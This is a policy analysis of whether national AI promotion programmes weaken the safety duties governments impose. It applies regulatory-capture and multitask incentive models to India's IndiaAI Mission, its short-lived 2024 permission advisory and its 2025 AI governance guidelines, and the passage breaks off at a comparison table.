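# How national AI promotion missions shape the safety obligations governments impose

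## Promotion, safety duties and how to tell whether one shapes the other

Many governments run programmes to build up a national artificial intelligence (AI) industry. They also decide what that industry must do to keep its products from causing harm, and in some countries a single ministry does both.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology is one of these. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the ministry's IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees over five years. The mission has since gathered 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) for affordable use, according to PIB, the government's press office. *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity* reports that the chips cost less than a dollar an hour and that the mission's chief executive is also a senior ministry official. On 8 October 2026 the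 minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within thirty days. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reports this promise alongside plans for 10,000 more GPUs and a list of approved companies that could bid for government AI projects.

The ministry that supplies start-ups with chips is also preparing the rules that may restrain them. Determining whether the first role weakens the second requires evidence beyond this overlap. A ministry in this position might write soft rules to protect its investment, strict rules for the same reason, or soft rules for reasons unrelated to the chips.

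### The jobs a state can hold

A promotion mission is a state programme to build up a national AI industry or speed the use of AI through money, computing power, land, procurement or political targets. A safety obligation is a voluntary or binding duty, meant to prevent harm, on those who build, supply or use AI. One policy can contain both. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI bills separately for safety and for industrial policy, because a bill can restrict some activities while encouraging others. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state temporarily relaxes some rules, combines the two on a small scale.

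"Promoter" is also too coarse a word for the roles a government can play in AI. A state can be a funder, paying for chips and research, or an owner, with shares that lose value when a regulator halts a product. As a customer, it buys AI systems and may want rigorous testing because failures will affect its own work. As a promoter in the narrow sense, it sets targets and champions national firms. It can also regulate, either as a rule-maker who writes the duties or as an enforcer who checks compliance and punishes violations. These roles can overlap. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that India may ask defence and aerospace users to prefer Indian models to foreign frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), which would make the state both a customer and a promoter.

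Governments differ in how they assign AI promotion and safety duties. In China, according to *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), the science ministry funds AI platforms while the Cyberspace Administration enforces data and security rules. Some institutions are designed to do both. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes and promotes nuclear technology, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends the same dual mandate for an international AI agency.

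Separation means placing promotion and safety regulation in different bodies. It can be partial, because the mandate, organisation, budget, appointments and reporting line can each be separate or shared. Shipton (2025), in *The Regulatory State*, lists ways a nominally independent regulator stays dependent: the government funds it, directs it, reviews it, and decides whether its leaders keep their posts. Shipton also asks whether enforcement belongs in the same agency as industry development. A growth duty legally requires a regulator to take account of economic growth, which gives an otherwise separate body some of the promoter's job.

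### Capture, with and without an industry behind it

The usual name for what critics fear here is regulatory capture, which means that regulation is steered, repeatedly or by design, away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's. Carpenter and Moss's definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) also requires that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar test to AI, under which a policy outcome counts as capture only if companies were involved and the public is worse off as a result.

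That boundary leaves out a case that matters for promotion missions. If a ministry with a target for data centres narrows a testing duty in its own draft, and no company has asked it to, the definitions above don't count this as capture. It is internal capture, in which safety work gives way to a promotion goal held by the same ministry or government, with or without pressure from industry. The idea has a basis in research on public agencies. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect those that are hard to measure and interfere with more measurable ones, and that this can happen even when no special interest has captured the agency.

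Both kinds of capture are hard to diagnose because people disagree about where the public interest lies. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named fourteen goals for AI regulation, including innovation and competitiveness. If growth is part of the public interest, a lighter safety duty may be a fair trade. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes a legislature has passed to define the public interest, then asking whether policy has moved away from them towards what industry wants. This test works for an agency applying an existing law, but it helps much less when the ministry promoting AI is drafting the law.

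### What a government actually requires

It is easier to agree on what duties exist. The obligation scale sorts them into six steps, from no AI-specific duty to a power to keep a system off the market. Most of the examples below come from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven countries and the European Union. The other two come from nuclear inspection and from Biber's account of American drug law.

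| Step | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No duty specific to AI, though general law applies | AI agents that act through other software: existing policy often fails to address who must monitor them or step in |
| Voluntary principles | Recommended practice, with no penalty for ignoring it | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute, NIST |
| Disclosure or labelling | A company must tell users, customers or the state something | EU makers of general-purpose models must inform the firms that build on them |
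| Risk assessment and testing | A company must look for harms and manage them | EU providers of high-risk systems must set up risk management |
| Incident reporting and inspection | Outsiders learn of failures or go in and look | International inspectors visit nuclear sites |
| Power to withhold or withdraw | An authority can keep a product from the public | The US Food and Drug Administration must ensure that new drugs are safe and effective |

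The step on the scale describes the kind of duty but indicates little about its force. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, but a later regulation changed the timetable for several of its high-risk duties. Each placement on the scale therefore needs a date and a note on whether anyone can enforce the duty.

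A comparison of safety duties also needs to record who carries each one. Model duties fall on developers and concern what a system can do. For example, a developer might have to test before release whether its model can break into computer networks. Content duties fall mostly on platforms and concern what people publish, such as an unlabelled deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video). Deepfakes were to be a major focus of India's planned rules, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). A government could be strict about content but lenient about the models built by developers it funds, and a single "strictness" score would hide this difference.

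Even among the companies that build AI products, it matters which ones bear the safety duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) points out that duties on general-purpose developers alone may exempt specialists who adapt the models for risky uses, while duties on the specialists alone may burden small firms and slow adoption. A government whose promotion mission backs one of these groups has an obvious incentive to place the duties on the other.

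### Four routes from promotion to weaker duties

A promotion mission can shape safety duties most directly through drafting. Whoever writes the first version of a law picks the definitions, thresholds and exemptions, and everyone else then argues from that text. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study, describing what industry wanted, said a weakened AI law might exempt particular companies or move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses deploying them. A ministry that promotes AI could make the same changes without industry asking if it drafted the law. In India, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a new AI Governance and Economic Group, whose name refers to both governance and the economy, was to press for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including chatbot makers.

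Rewards are a second route by which promotion can affect safety duties. A minister can announce a number of GPUs or a sum invested, but not an accident that a testing rule prevented, which is Biber's point about goals that are hard to measure. Reporting a figure for safety may not fix this. Shipton notes that regulators often report outputs, such as the number of inspections, and that outside a few fields like aviation safety these are poor measures of whether the public is safer.

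Officials also depend on AI companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between companies and regulators make AI especially prone to regulatory capture. A promotion mission probably deepens this dependence, because a ministry that allocates chips and awards contracts already has contacts at firms whom it can ask what a test would cost. An AI safety institute, a state body that tests and studies AI models, can give a second opinion. But these institutes usually can't compel access, so they too may see only what companies agree to show them.

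The last route is fear of losing investment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which the AI company Anthropic urged the US government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that failing to meet AI's energy needs endangered American leadership while others were courting American AI companies. That warning was about energy, but much the same argument can be made about safety duties, and it is a common one. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles published around four AI policy events, and claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" dominated one of the two most prevalent categories. The count covers what the articles reported, so it cannot establish that any particular duty would otherwise have been stronger. The fear can also arise without a threat from a company,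 because a minister who has promised a data centre can foresee losing it.

### When promotion could strengthen duties

Promotion could plausibly strengthen safety obligations instead. People and businesses may hold back from a technology they distrust, so a government that wants adoption has a reason to make the technology trustworthy. Carvão and colleagues note that regulation can create the predictability that long-term investors want. Shipton gives the example of aviation, where airlines, manufacturers and pilots largely share the regulator's aim of safe travel, and confidence in the system makes the whole industry more usable.

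If this motive drives a promoter, its effect should be strongest on duties the public can see, such as labels on synthetic video, and weaker on inspections of a developer's internal testing. Strict duties can also serve promotion by burdening foreign rivals more than domestic firms. A strict duty from a ministry that promotes AI is therefore not by itself evidence that safety came first.

### Other explanations for light duties

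When a country has a large promotion mission and few safety obligations, the mission may be the reason the obligations are few. At least four other causes could produce the same combination, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

1. The country may have few or no domestic frontier developers. Prabhakar and colleagues describe a frontier that American companies lead, with Chinese ones some months behind, and a legislature elsewhere may see little point in model duties for companies it doesn't have. In that case similar countries without a promotion mission should have equally light model duties.
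2. The United States may be pressing for light rules, or a government may expect it to. Washington revoked its own executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and turned to removing barriers to development. Export controls can decide who gets advanced chips, so a country that depends on American hardware has a reason to avoid annoying its supplier. Softening of this kind should follow trade talks more closely than domestic investment plans.
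3. The administration may be too weak to do more. Shipton finds regulators habitually short of money and overloaded with tasks. A ministry in that condition should be late with its other rules as well, and should struggle to enforce the duties it already has.
4. Officials may sincerely judge that existing law suffices. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported the view of India's top IT official that existing laws had dealt with the early problems but that new risks might call for a dedicated law. By late October, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the minister was saying that the risks now warranted one. A view that moves as the risks change is roughly what sincerity would look like.

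These can all be true at once, and promotion can contribute to them. For instance, a ministry that assigns its staff to distributing chips has fewer people to write rules, so its weak capacity is partly a result of the mission.

### What would count as evidence

Carpenter and Moss complain that people who study regulation too often treat a plausible story of capture as a proven one. They cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only that one interested observer predicted capture. Similarly, a minister's speech about not stifling innovation does not by itself prove that a promotion mission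 shaped safety obligations.

One kind of evidence that would carry more weight is a sequence in which a draft contains a duty, a promoting ministry or official intervenes, and the next draft has a weaker duty or none. The case is stronger if the record includes the reasons given and no other event between the drafts explains the change. It also matters how often promoters intervened and the duty survived, since a collection of only softened duties would prove very little.

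Promotion would also be a serious candidate explanation if countries with bigger promotion missions, or with promotion and safety in one ministry, imposed lighter safety duties than otherwise similar countries. But the eight jurisdictions that Prabhakar and colleagues compare are too few to test this, because four rival explanations, each present or absent, make sixteen combinations. The eight were also chosen deliberately, and the framework covers written policy but not enforcement.

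India's consultation paper shows how demanding these standards are. It missed its deadline, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation on 6 December. New capabilities could be a good reason to rethink a draft and make it stricter. The delay would also be consistent with an overstretched office, or with a ministry reconsidering whether to burden its own country's start-ups. Successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change, could help distinguish between these explanations.

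Records of promotion goals influencing a safety duty are least likely to exist where that influence is most worrying, which is when one ministry both promotes AI and sets the safety duties. If two ministries disagree about a duty, one has to write to the other, and the letter may surface later. A single ministry can settle on a compromise before there is any draft to compare.

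## What theory predicts when one body promotes and regulates

Economic theory can suggest when a ministry that both promotes and regulates an industry is likely to trade safety against promotion, and what evidence that might leave. Much of this theory grew out of attempts to explain why regulated industries so often get rules they like, a question about pressure from outside government.

### Why organised industries get favourable rules

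Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something industries buy from politicians. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can use this power to get four things: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Stigler thought industries usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. By his figures, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

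Industries give political parties votes, campaign money and services in return for these favours. Most voters lose too little from any one favour to learn about it, let alone fight it. But a politician who refuses ten large industries gives each of them a reason to help elect someone else. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry only 7,000 pounds of cargo if they competed with trains by serving two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Someone who read only the 7,000-pound limit might have taken it for a rule to protect the roads.

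Stigler's theory predicts that AI rules will suit the best-organised firms, but such rules aren't necessarily light. A few large developers might want fewer duties, or an expensive licence that smaller rivals can't afford.

Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's article, and adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. They add that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from agency officials, though the two groups face different incentives. The economist Sam Peltzman later amended the theory so that a regulator seeks support from consumers as well as industry, and no group gets everything it wants.

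### Capture without a lobbyist

Stigler's theory assumes that an industry offers officials something in return for favorable regulation. In internal capture there may be no such exchange, because the ministry already has its own reasons to protect the industry. What its officials know and believe then matters more than what anyone offers them. A reply to Stigler published by ProMarket argues that it almost always matters whether regulators expect a rule to do good, and that researchers should therefore ask what information regulators receive and find credible.

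Tirole (1993) argues in *The Internal Organization of Government* that officials can favour a group because they know more than the politicians and voters they answer to, and that a group has most influence when it benefits from officials withholding information. A developer whose model fails a safety test benefits if officials withhold the result. If a ministry has funded that developer, the minister benefits too, and so has a reason to withhold the result even if the developer doesn't ask.

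Stigler wrote that the only way to get a different railroad commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads. This suggests a way to model a ministry that both promotes and regulates AI, which is to ask what its officials are rewarded for. The question applies even if no AI company has approached the ministry.

### A model with two tasks

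Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who gives a worker several tasks, can't observe the worker's effort directly, and bases pay on imperfect measures of performance. The worker puts effort into each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the burden of extra effort. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore has a reason to drill the skills on the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, even if everyone agrees that these matter.

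In a simple version for AI, the worker is a government agency and the employer is the cabinet. The agency puts effort e1 into promoting AI and e2 into safety, and the cabinet rewards these at rates b1 and b2. The rewards needn't be money. Tirole argues that governments make little use of performance pay and that officials work largely for a higher post, re-election or a better job later. So b1 could be how much another data centre helps a minister's career.

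The agency's effort costs it

½(e1² + e2²) + γ·e1·e2

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder to supply than the last. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because the same few engineers must do both, and negative if it makes the other easier, as when running a computing centre teaches officials how developers train their models.

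The agency chooses the efforts that maximise its rewards minus this cost. At that point, the reward for each task equals the cost of a little more effort on it:

b1 = e1 + γ·e2

b2 = e2 + γ·e1

The first equation gives e1 = b1 − γ·e2. Putting this into the second gives b2 = e2 + γ·b1 − γ²·e2, and therefore

e2 = (b2 − γ·b1) / (1 − γ²)

If this is negative, the agency does no safety work. A separate safety regulator with no promotion task sets e2 = b2.

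The table shows the results if promotion earns a reward of 1 and safety earns 0.6. The cost function and numbers are illustrative and don't come from Holmstrom and Milgrom.

| Arrangement | Promotion effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate bodies | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One body, competing tasks (γ = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One body, unrelated tasks (γ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One body, tasks that help each other (γ = −0.5) | 1.73 | 1.47 |

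When the tasks compete, combining them in one body cuts safety effort by more than three quarters and promotion effort by only 7%, even though nobody in the example has lobbied or dislikes safety. If the cabinet then raises the promotion reward from 1 to 1.2 and leaves the safety reward unchanged, safety effort falls to zero. To get safety effort back to 0.6 with the promotion reward at 1, the cabinet would have to raise the safety reward to 0.95.

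When the tasks help each other, the combined body does better at both, and a larger promotion reward also increases safety effort. In the model, whether combining the roles works better therefore depends on γ, which could differ between duties. For example, a ministry's computing centre might help it judge developers' test results but make it reluctant to halt a training run on its own chips.

When the tasks compete, effort costs the two separate bodies 0.68 in total and the combined body 0.51, so part of the separate regulator's advantage comes from having a second staff. The example also assumes that separate bodies do not affect each other, but in a country with few AI engineers they would compete for the same people.

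### Why safety tends to earn the weaker reward

The example assumed that safety earns less than promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests why this may be common. When tasks don't affect each other, the employer's best reward for a task is

b = B / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the noise in the performance measure. A noisy measure makes the reward depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that risk. If B, r and c all equal 1, the reward should be 0.8 for a task with noise of 0.25, but only 0.2 for an equally valuable task with noise of 4.

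A cabinet can count the GPUs in a public computing centre, but safety results are noisy because serious accidents are rare. If the chance of one in a given year were 2% under a careful regulator and 4% under a careless one, a year without an accident would be 98% likely under the first and 96% likely under the second. The cabinet could therefore learn almost nothing from such a year about which regulator it has.

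Officials' career concerns can make the imbalance last. Tirole compares officials with students who could study mathematics or Latin. If universities select on mathematics, students neglect Latin, and their Latin grades then reveal little about their talent, so universities are right to ignore those grades. The same could happen in an AI ministry where everyone expects ambitious officials to work on investment. Tirole thinks a clear statute or a forceful leader can sometimes change such expectations.

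A serious objection to using this model to explain neglect is that the employer chooses the rewards and should foresee their effects. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an important task is impossible to measure, the employer may do best to offer no bonus for the measurable one either. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since the builder might rush the work. By the same reasoning, a cabinet that cared about safety would play down its GPU targets. If it keeps advertising them, it may not have noticed the problem, or it may value promotion more than safety. In the latter case, the neglect is government policy, and reorganisation won't fix it.

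Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. This is close to a formal case for separating promotion from regulation, although it applies to tasks that compete for attention and relies on some extra assumptions. Separation would also leave safety officials with weak rewards, so they would have to work mostly because they thought the job worth doing.

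### Hearing both sides

A body with two opposed tasks may neglect one of them, and it may also have little reason to find out the facts. Tirole gives an early version of the argument that Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) later developed in *Advocates*.

Suppose a government can tighten an AI testing duty, loosen it or leave it alone. An official can search for evidence for tightening, evidence for loosening, or both. Each search takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. Evidence on only one side changes the duty, but evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves it as it was. The official's superiors can observe the decision more easily than the research behind it, so they reward the official when the duty changes.

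If x is 0.6, an official who searches on one side gets a change 60% of the time. Searching on both sides lowers this to 48%, because a change requires exactly one search to succeed (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search takes more effort and makes the reward less likely, so the official doesn't do it. The government can solve this by appointing two advocates and paying each one only when that advocate's side wins. Both will search if each is offered a reward of at least K/(x(1 − x)), or about 4.2K in this example.

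In a single AI ministry, then, officials who discover both that a model can help hackers and that a testing duty would ruin several start-ups may get little reward for their work. Two ministries would each have a reason to establish one of these facts, but they would also have reasons to hide evidence. A ministry of industry might keep quiet about a dangerous model, and a safety regulator might keep quiet about a useless test. Tirole expects this to produce some deadlock, with the status quo surviving because one side has concealed evidence and the other has found none. The case for separate advocates also disappears if superiors can reward good evidence directly, since one official would then search for evidence on both sides.

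### Two ministries under one cabinet

Tirole's argument assumes that the decision-maker weighs the evidence and picks the best policy for society, which he admits is a strong assumption. A prime minister who has promised to make the country an AI leader could decide against a safety ministry even after it had proved its case.

Tirole makes a related point about state-owned companies, where a ministry that wants a company's projects to go ahead may oversee it in normal times and a stricter finance ministry may take control when costs overrun. The threat of that transfer gives the company a reason to control its costs. But Tirole notes that the finance ministry needs some independence, because a prime minister who systematically took over the ministries' tasks would recreate a single boss. A comparable arrangement for AI might move the decision to release a model from the promoting ministry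 to a stricter body whenever a test result crossed a set threshold. It would fail for the same reason if the prime minister could take the decision back.

In the worked example, putting safety in its own ministry would remove the competition for staff time, but the cabinet would still set the safety reward. If the safety minister's career also depends on growth, some of the promotion reward returns. A growth duty on a separate regulator could bring back some of that reward too.

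Staff habits matter too, and they may outlast a change in rewards. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole 2015), drawing partly on Biber's work on neglected goals, describes how the US Forest Service put timber production ahead of conflicting duties such as protecting wildlife. The service hired and trained rangers with that aim, weeded out nonconformists, and moved rangers around so that they didn't grow too close to local communities. These practices also helped rangers across the country make fairly consistent decisions. An AI ministry that has spent years recruiting people to build an industry might likewise keep putting the industry first after a safety law passes.

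A regulator devoted to safety can also neglect part of its job. Carrigan and Poole report that the US Food and Drug Administration built its reputation on approving new drugs and gave less attention to drugs already on sale. An AI regulator could similarly test models thoroughly before release but give little attention to what happens afterwards.

One remedy is to give another agency a say over the goal that the first one neglects, an idea that Carrigan and Poole take from DeShazo and Freeman (2005). Under the US Endangered Species Act, an agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing anything that might harm an endangered species, and the service then gives its opinion. This in effect lets one agency lobby another, with a legal right to be heard. Similarly, a single AI ministry could keep both jobs but be required to get an AI safety institute's opinion on each draft rule.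 If the jobs were split between two ministries under one cabinet, a published opinion would make it harder for the prime minister to overrule the safety side quietly.

Separation has costs that these remedies partly avoid. Carrigan and Poole say that a combined agency can share information between its missions and avoid duplicate work and turf wars. Statistical studies of American agencies can help show how often these benefits outweigh the confusion of having several goals.

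### The case against any central AI regulator

The theories so far assume that a public body should regulate AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator is a poor choice wherever in government it is placed. Ball relies on public choice economics, which studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own interests. Even without corruption, regulators may defer to AI companies because the companies know more. But Ball puts more weight on the other industries that AI threatens, including law, medicine, education, finance and the media. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. For instance, they might ask that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman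 on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives a similar example, in which property owners use rules to block a wind farm.

Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly. He also compares government regulation to a monopoly and asks why people who value competition elsewhere accept a single supplier of regulation. He doubts that agencies can keep up, because overseeing AI will probably require using it and governments adopt new technology slowly. Governments may also underfund the work. Ball says Congress has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though those controls often win support from both parties. Developers, too, may not share sensitive information with a body that could use it against them.

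Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify their safety practices, and in return they would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Some of the best replies come from Ball's own paper. He accepts that these political pressures threaten any regulation and that competing private bodies would reduce them only "imperfectly". He also acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable experts despite the limits on government pay. Carrigan and Coglianese's objections to Stigler also apply to public choice arguments, since some officials join an agency because they believe in its mission.

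Under the multitask model, private certifiers may also put winning clients ahead of preventing accidents, because clients are far easier to count. A developer who finds one certifier too strict can try another. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and government oversight would help, but some public body would then have to decide which certifiers are good enough. If that body is also the ministry promoting AI, it would face the same conflict between promotion and safety when it judges certifiers.

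Ball's argument could favour a combined ministry over a separate safety regulator. If the main danger is that lawyers or media companies will use safety rules to hold AI back, a ministry with a promotion mission has a reason to resist them. Ball and the critics of combined ministries worry about opposite mistakes, and a government could make both by imposing heavy rules on using AI in a law firm and light ones on the developer who built the model.

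### Predictions that evidence can test

If promotion and safety compete inside a ministry, safety work should slow after the government raises its promotion targets, even without requests from companies. The slowdown should be greatest where results are hardest to see. Inspections and incident follow-up should slow before the labeling of synthetic images does, and work on model duties before work on content duties. If promotion and safety work help each other, a bigger promotion mission should increase safety work, and separate regulators should be short of technical knowledge.

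Stigler's theory instead predicts that duties will soften where AI companies are well organised and soon after they lobby, and that the surviving duties will weigh more on newcomers than on established firms. If duties soften in a country with few companies to lobby for it, that would suggest internal capture, unless foreign pressure or weak administration explains it. Ball's account predicts that central regulators will, over time, accumulate rules that protect the professions AI competes with.

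Separating regulation from promotion should matter most when it changes what officials gain from doing safety work. A renamed safety office should behave much as before if the same minister still decides its budget and its director's future. Independent appointments and funding should make more difference, unless a duty to promote growth offsets them. Past separations in other industries can test this if the records show which of these arrangements changed.

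Under the advocates model, two opposed bodies would also document more evidence than one combined body but deadlock more often. The model would be less credible if combined ministries regularly published strong evidence against their own projects.

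## India: one ministry for computing power, policy and the coming law

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the country's AI promotion mission and drafts its general AI rules, so any conflict between the two jobs should show up in the ministry's work. MeitY has changed its position on AI regulation several times since 2023, and the timing of each change gives some idea of what caused it.

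### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

Most of the Mission's visible work is supplying cheap computing power. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a MeitY committee's policy document, reports that by the end of August 2025 the Mission offered start-ups, researchers and developers 38,231 GPUs at subsidised rates. The total seems to have hardly changed over the next half year. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary of the same policy, still put it at just over 38,000 in February 2026, against a target of 100,000. The New Indian Express reported that in October the minister estimated demand for another 10,000 GPUs and announced a first tender for 5,000. Adding all 10,000 to the February total would leave the Mission less than halfway to its target.

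The Mission's latest budget is modest too. Omkar reports in *India's multilayered, decentralised and principle-driven AI governance framework* that it got 10 billion rupees for 2026–27. An even split of the five-year budget would have given it more than twice as much.

The Mission also funds companies that build AI models. In its first phase it backed four start-ups, offering to cover up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of the support as grants and 60% in exchange for equity held by the state. By late July 2026 the government had identified 20 Indian model proposals and approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni's column for privacy professionals, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). Those hours would be enough to run 38,000 chips for about ten days.

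India's AI Safety Institute is also part of the Mission. It does research, drafts standards and tests systems, but Ravindran and colleagues list it as an advisory body and assign enforcement to sector regulators. If the institute found a serious fault in a model the Mission had funded, it would be reporting on its own parent body's investment. India has had a similar debate about its nuclear regulator. Both the institute and the Mission come under MeitY, which the committee described as "responsible for overall adoption and regulation of AI systems".

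### A permission rule that lasted two weeks

MeitY once sought the strongest power on the obligation scale, the power to keep a system from the public. On 1 March 2024, the same month that the cabinet approved the Mission, it issued an advisory to social media companies and other platforms. The advisory told them to get the ministry's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to Indian users (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024). They also had to label such models as fallible and report to the ministry within 15 days.

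The advisory had little legal force, because such notices are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. But Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, called this one "the future of regulation" and wrote that firms which complied would avoid lawsuits from consumers. According to *India advises pre approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*, he also said it applied to "significant" platforms, a term he did not define, and not to start-ups. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said it was aimed at AI for social media and not at AI for farming or health care. Ministers had thus excused many of the firms and uses that the Mission was meant to help before they changed the advisory's text.

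Many Indian and foreign entrepreneurs and investors still objected, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* (2024) reported that the new version no longer required companies to get permission or submit a status report. Companies could now release an unreliable model if they labelled it, so in two weeks the duty had moved from the top step of the scale to disclosure.

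This is the best-documented softening in India's record, but it is weak evidence of internal capture. Industry objected publicly, so ordinary pressure from companies can explain the change. The first version was also a poor safety rule. It did not define terms such as "under-tested", so companies could not know what would earn them permission. Nachiappan took the quick reversal as a sign that the government's approach was nimble.

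Safety may not have been the reason for the advisory either. The Internet Governance Project described it as part of closer scrutiny of foreign technology companies before a national election, and noted that it followed an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot to a journalist's question about the prime minister. For *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers and researchers. One official suggested that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and that MeitY itself favoured a light touch. Another, who was helping to frame India's AI policy, said MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

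If the first official was right, the permission rule came from outside the ministry that promotes AI, and that ministry removed it once companies complained. This would fit the theory that a promoter prefers to impose lighter duties. But the official spoke anonymously, and the advisory was by then so unpopular that people in government had good reason to attribute it to somebody else.

### Guidelines written partly by the Mission's staff

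MeitY's next general statement on AI took much longer. In January 2025 it published a draft report on AI governance, which drew more than 2,500 submissions, and in July it appointed a committee to review them and write the final guidelines. The guidelines came out on 5 November 2025. Of the committee's eleven listed members, five held posts in MeitY or the Mission, including the Mission's chief operating officer, and none came from a regulator. Mohanty, who had co-written the interview study, was also a member.

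In the committee's brief, MeitY and the government's Principal Scientific Adviser asked for a framework that would promote innovation and adoption while reducing risks. They also asked for practical guidance that would make it easier to do business and help Indian firms compete abroad.

One of the committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". It says that, all other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read strictly, this applies only when the arguments for and against a duty are equally strong. But regulators rarely know whether they are, so in practice the principle could lead them to leave companies alone in many uncertain cases.

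MeitY's committee adapted its seven principles, including this preference for innovation, from a report on AI in finance that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and banking regulator, had commissioned. The preference had therefore reached a regulator that doesn't supply GPUs, even though it is what one would expect from a ministry that promotes AI.

Most of the committee's recommendations fall on the voluntary step of the scale. It wanted companies to publish transparency reports, adopt industry codes and give people a way to complain. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents that people could report to without the threat of penalties. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which would rule out most measures like the March 2024 advisory. It also wanted existing regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology,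 which leaves little room for model duties.

The committee gave several reasons for favoring light regulation. Existing laws covered many harms, such as deepfake impersonation. Regulators had limited capacity, and no single regulator was responsible for emerging technologies. The committee also wanted to build trust "without introducing burdensome regulations during the nascent stage of ecosystem development". Some voluntary measures could become mandatory as the industry matured.

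That last argument is the clearest written link between promotion and light safety duties in India. Critics can reply, for instance, that a young industry can still cause serious harm. Nothing in the argument suggests that officials hid a danger to protect a start-up. Some of the committee's arguments for promoting AI also favoured safety. In a foreword, S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and top civil servant, warned that without strong trust and safety measures, the Mission's other work might hold back the adoption of AI.

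### A governance group without regulators

The guidelines also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government. On 13 April 2026 MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group, whose membership differs from the one proposed. The table compares the committee's proposal with the group set up by MeitY's memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026).

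| | Proposed in November 2025 | Created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
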